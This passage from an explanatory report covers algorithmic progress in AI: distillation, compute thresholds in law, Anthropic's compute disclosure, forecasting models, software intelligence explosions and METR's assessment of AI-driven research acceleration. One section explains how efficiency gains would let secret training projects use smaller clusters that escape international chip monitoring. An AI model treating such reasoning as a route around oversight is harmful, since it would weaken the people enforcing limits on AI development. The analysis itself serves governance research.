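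Comparing two models suggests an even faster rate, though not a believable trend. Epoch AI's data give Kimi K2.5 an ECI score of 148.2 and an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0 with an estimated 11 times as much compute. If the two were equally capable, this would be a gain of about 170× a year. But GPT-5's compute estimate is speculative, and two companies can differ in efficiency at any time. The comparison does show that a well-funded follower can come close to a leader's model with much less compute.

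At $2 per chip-hour, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost around $8 million, which takes a well-funded developer. The lag of open models is therefore little help in predicting when $100,000 will be enough to train one. The lag matters more than the formula for people who only want to use the capability, because they can download the weights. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

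### Can followers make up for less compute?

Ho asks whether Chinese and open-model developers can keep up with the leaders with about a tenth of the compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. A new method that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, so followers can close it only with something that helps them more than it helps the leaders.

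Inventing better algorithms probably doesn't help followers catch up with leaders. Followers may take risks on efficient designs because they are short of compute, but leaders can run more experiments and pay more for staff. Leaders also benefit more from methods whose gains grow with scale. Private data could give them a further advantage, though Pilz and colleagues note that better algorithms can reduce how much data a model needs.

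Copying helps more, especially once a leader has shown that something works. A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and before DeepMind published the details. The team's system scored 80.3% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and used perhaps half the training compute. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But followers still need time to work out what a leader did, and then perhaps three months for a new training run. Leaders also copy from followers, which is easy when the followers publish their models.

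Distillation is the most promising route. Ho estimates that it can save several-fold in compute across a broad range of abilities. It doesn't take much data, either. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 4 billion tokens of output from its reasoning model R1, with these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
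| Distilled | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA Diamond. Capabilities can therefore become affordable at very different times, even when they come from the same model. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

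If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of three, a tenfold gap in compute becomes an effective gap of 3.3. The follower's wait at 10× a year then falls from 10 months to about 5.5, close to the observed lags. Scher's 20× and 60× figures already include savings from distillation, so a forecaster who uses them shouldn't count it again.

Ho concludes that these methods narrow a tenfold gap but probably don't close it. Leading developers could also restrict access to their best models, which would make distillation harder, or use those models to speed up their own research. He thinks the gap between US and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years because of chip export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China.

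### Training compute as a legal threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. It uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

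In the United States, California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 2023 federal executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOP as a reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At the chip prices above, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million.

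A compute threshold is practical because developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until it exists. Pilz and colleagues also argue that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks for a time, because those developers tend to discover dangerous capabilities first.

Algorithmic progress steadily weakens a fixed compute threshold. If training a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, it will take 10²⁵ after 2.1 years at a gain of 3× a year, one year at 10×, and about seven months at 60×. Hardware prices don't change these times, because the laws set their thresholds in operations rather than dollars.

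### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took far less. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that outsiders had generally overestimated its training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

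There had been earlier signs that the best model needn't come from the largest training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

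The lower threshold would cover more of today's strong models, but by the calculation above, a tenfold reduction makes up for only about one to two years of progress at 3× to 10× a year. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. A regulator could use these figures to decide which developers to examine, even if none of their training runs was very large.

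### Verifying limits on AI development

The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips. One commenter, backslashN, calls it really bad news for most of them. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public because its developers expect monitors to watch every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier training needs less compute than they assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan's developers assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

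A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips, if each chip runs at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. A tenfold gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips needed to 1,000 for the same training time, and a cluster of that size would be much easier to hide.

Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the statement covers most but not all of the released models, and that Anthropic's strongest may have used more compute. He guesses that one of these, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Reproducing it would then still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. He also suggests that one of the smaller Claude models may have learned partly from a larger one. If so, its training compute understates what a developer without access to the larger model would need to reproduce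 it.

Nesov's objection is a good reason not to treat 10²⁶ FLOP as the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities. But even if his guesses are right, monitors gain only limited time. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁵ a year later. An agreement that made new algorithms public would also remove one of the obstacles that slow followers.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes checking how companies use all their compute, not only their large training runs. Companies would regularly disclose how much goes to serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, and independent auditors would verify the figures. The companies would then shift compute away from capability research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration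 of AI research by a year, which they consider too little on its own. This approach would cover the experiments that produce better algorithms, however small the final runs become, but auditors would still need another way to find undeclared chips.

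## Algorithmic progress in forecasts of future capability

How soon other developers can match today's best model depends on catch-up progress. How capable the best models will become depends on frontier progress and on how fast the leading developers increase their training compute. Most quantitative forecasts combine the two in three steps:

1. Multiply the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly gain from better algorithms to get the growth in effective compute.
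2. Estimate how much effective compute a future capability needs.
3. Calculate when effective compute will reach that amount.

If training compute grows 4× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year. A capability that needs 10,000 times today's effective compute would then arrive in ln 10,000 / ln 12 ≈ 3.7 years. Other rates give these waits:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Years if training compute grows 4× a year | Years if it grows 1.5× a year |
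|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| 2× | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3× | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 10× | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 50× | 1.7 | 2.1 |

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The wait varies across that interval by less than three years if compute keeps growing quickly, but by more than six if compute growth slows to 1.5× a year.

The table keeps the target at 10,000× whatever the algorithmic rate. Whether that is right depends on where the target comes from.

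### Three models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain. Her "biological anchors" ranged from the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood to the computation performed over all of evolution. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement roughly every two to three years, and her median date for transformative AI was 2050. Over five years, that rate of halving gives a 3× to 6× gain, while Epoch AI's later estimate of a halving every eight months gives about 180×. Because the initial compute requirement is based on biology, faster algorithmic progress directly brings the forecast date forward, as in the table.

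Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) embeds the same kind of calculation in a model of the whole economy. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which automates a larger share of work tasks. Automation raises output, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI. Algorithmic progress therefore depends on research spending instead of proceeding at a fixed rate. Users can change the returns to that spending and the requirements for full automation. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and ignores how gains vary with scale. The model also leaves out data quality, which may account for much of the measured progress.

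The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group originally derived the effective compute needed for this milestone from METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call that method serviceable but very weak, because nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would have. They added two alternatives, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the second, in which they estimate how fast the speedup minus one doubles and extend the trend. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast today and the excess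 of 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work twice as fast in six months and three times as fast in a year.

| Model | Algorithmic progress | What sets the target |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | A fixed yearly rate | The brain and evolution |
| GATE | A result of spending on research | An assumption that users can change |
| AI Futures model | A result of research, with AI doing a growing share | Trends in time horizon, coding speedup or revenue |

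When a forecast bases its target on recent trends, a higher estimate of the algorithmic rate also raises the target. Suppose that three more years of the current trend would produce an Automated Coder, and that compute has been growing 4× a year. The target is then 1,728 times today's effective compute if algorithms improve 3× a year, and 64,000 times if they improve 10×, but the date is the same in both cases. The dates differ only if something else changes, such as compute growth. If that slows to 1.5× a year, the wait is 5.0 years at the lower algorithmic rate and 4.1 at the higher one. An error in the current algorithmic rate therefore affects this kind of forecast much less than one with a biological target.

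METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives some support to this. Steeper diminishing returns to software research and slower automation delayed the predicted date most, while the other inputs had modest effects. METR still considers the measurement of algorithmic progress one of two key uncertainties, the other being how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can do. By 2035 in the model, AI automates over 99% of AI research and development, and software efficiency has risen by between a thousandfold and 100 million-fold.

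The AI Futures forecasts have also moved mainly for other reasons. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. On a steady exponential trend, the second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months.

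### When AI does the research

In these models, better algorithms can produce more or better AI researchers, which then find further improvements faster. If this feedback becomes strong enough to accelerate progress without additional chips, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion. Whether that happens depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Davidson describes a common way to estimate this:

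r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

With an r of 2, each doubling of research inputs goes with two doublings of efficiency. The threshold is 1. To see why, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that each doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. If twice as many researchers do twice as much work per month, and the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go as follows:

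| r | Extra work for each new doubling | Length of successive doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much as the last | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

The number of researchers doubles each time in all three cases. When r is below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster and progress speeds up. At an r of 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the process.

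Published estimates of r are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1. Ho discusses two corrections, one that would raise the estimates and one that would lower them. Some of the estimates assume that algorithms improve only 3× a year, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider too low. If research inputs also grow 3× a year, that rate gives an r of 1, while Ho's best guess of 10× a year gives an r of ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1.

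The other correction lowers r. Experiments suggest that much of the measured gain came from applying more compute to a few scale-dependent innovations. During a software intelligence explosion, training runs could hardly grow, so gains would have to come from research without much more compute. Ho thinks the net effect is unclear because the evidence for scale dependence is shaky and automated researchers might find ways around the limit. He also points out that capabilities improved over the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute. Better data probably explains that more easily than scale-dependent innovations do.

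Davidson agrees that scale dependence lowers r but expects a small effect, because of how he thinks AI companies measure their progress. In his invented example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The gain from the new algorithms depends on the comparison:

- **The usual method.** The 2025 algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, which took 3 × 10²⁵. The gain is about 3×.
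- **Compute held fixed.** The company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, so the gain is 2.5×.

The second method is closer to the conditions of a software intelligence explosion. The two results are similar because training compute grew only threefold between the models, and because a comparison with last year's methods leaves out most of the benefit of scaling up older ideas. For instance, the 2025 curve already includes the Transformer's growing advantage over earlier designs, so additional compute can inflate only the gains from the year's new algorithms.

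A small correction can still decide the outcome if r is close to 1. The usual method gives 3.3× before rounding, and correcting that to 2.5× lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 1.3 would fall to about 1, and the 2.1 from Ho's best guess would fall to 1.6. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure their gains, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

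The most detailed outside evidence on this feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

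METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

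The doubling depends on which models and methods are used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Without them, he says, one could still argue that a single strong model had caused a jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

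Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Outsiders therefore can't calculate r from the report.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

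1. Effective compute grows through both training compute and algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. For example, if each had contributed one unit of growth a year, algorithms would have to contribute three to raise the total from two to four.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If their labour and this compute matter equally, and the compute does not grow faster than before, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, she uses this range of 4 to 9 times.
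3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. To sustain the pace, the labour speedup has to keep growing, so she puts today's figure at perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times. Cotra compares this to each researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, which she stresses is different from having ten times as many researchers. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. That threshold is a doubling in the speed of progress, plausibly because of AI, and Anthropic had said it might reach it imminently.

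Her estimate depends heavily on overall progress being twice as fast. If it is only 1.4 times as fast, the first step gives algorithmic progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the second gives a labour speedup of about 3 times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but Anthropic may also have increased the compute it uses for experiments. When AI helps researchers produce ideas and code faster, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute for testing. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

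software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the resulting acceleration on a logarithmic scale and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same ratio attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes. If the acceleration were a doubling, AI would contribute a factor of about 1.36, research compute 1.28 and other causes 1.15.

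The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic increased research compute in proportion, which the public report does not confirm. Additional compute has to come from new chips or be diverted from training and customers, so it may get more expensive as a company uses more. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Attribution also depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic added the compute because AI had made more experiments worthwhile, AI indirectly caused that part too.

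Research compute matters for both Cotra's estimate and the feedback argument. If compute grew in step with labour, algorithms could improve 2 to 3 times as fast with a labour speedup of only 2 to 3 times, far below Cotra's 10. In a software intelligence explosion, however, research compute would stay nearly fixed. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone raises the pace by a factor of only 1.46. If r was estimated from past data in which labour and compute grew together, r would have to exceed about 1.8 (1/0.55) instead of 1. In the illustration above, the original 2.1 would exceed this threshold, but 1.6 would not.

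Other forecasters used METR's estimate almost at once. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. That would put it five months ahead of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast AI development. All of them now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Replacing the 80% with Tadepalli's 44%, published later that month, would reduce the AI-driven speedup to about 1.4-fold.

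### Forecasts against outcomes

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the public. AI experts were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the largest misses were in mathematics and coding:

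| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
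| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of a survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older trend. He also misread logarithmic curves. On such a curve, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 10% to 12%.

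Neither reason is an error about algorithmic progress itself. Reasoning models probably contributed to the faster trend, but models also improved because of more compute. Benchmark forecasters seldom specify how much improvement they expect from compute and how much from algorithms, so the scores alone can't show which expectation was wrong.

AI 2027 allows a better test because its creators graded several inputs separately. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Growth in compute was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. By November, METR's assessment put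 that contribution ahead of the scenario.

Published compute figures would help show where forecasters who reasoned from compute misjudged algorithmic progress. If they assumed more training compute than developers used and still expected too little capability, they must have underestimated the contribution of better algorithms, data and reinforcement learning. However, Todd's explanation of his own forecasting errors suggests that he mostly extrapolated benchmark trends.
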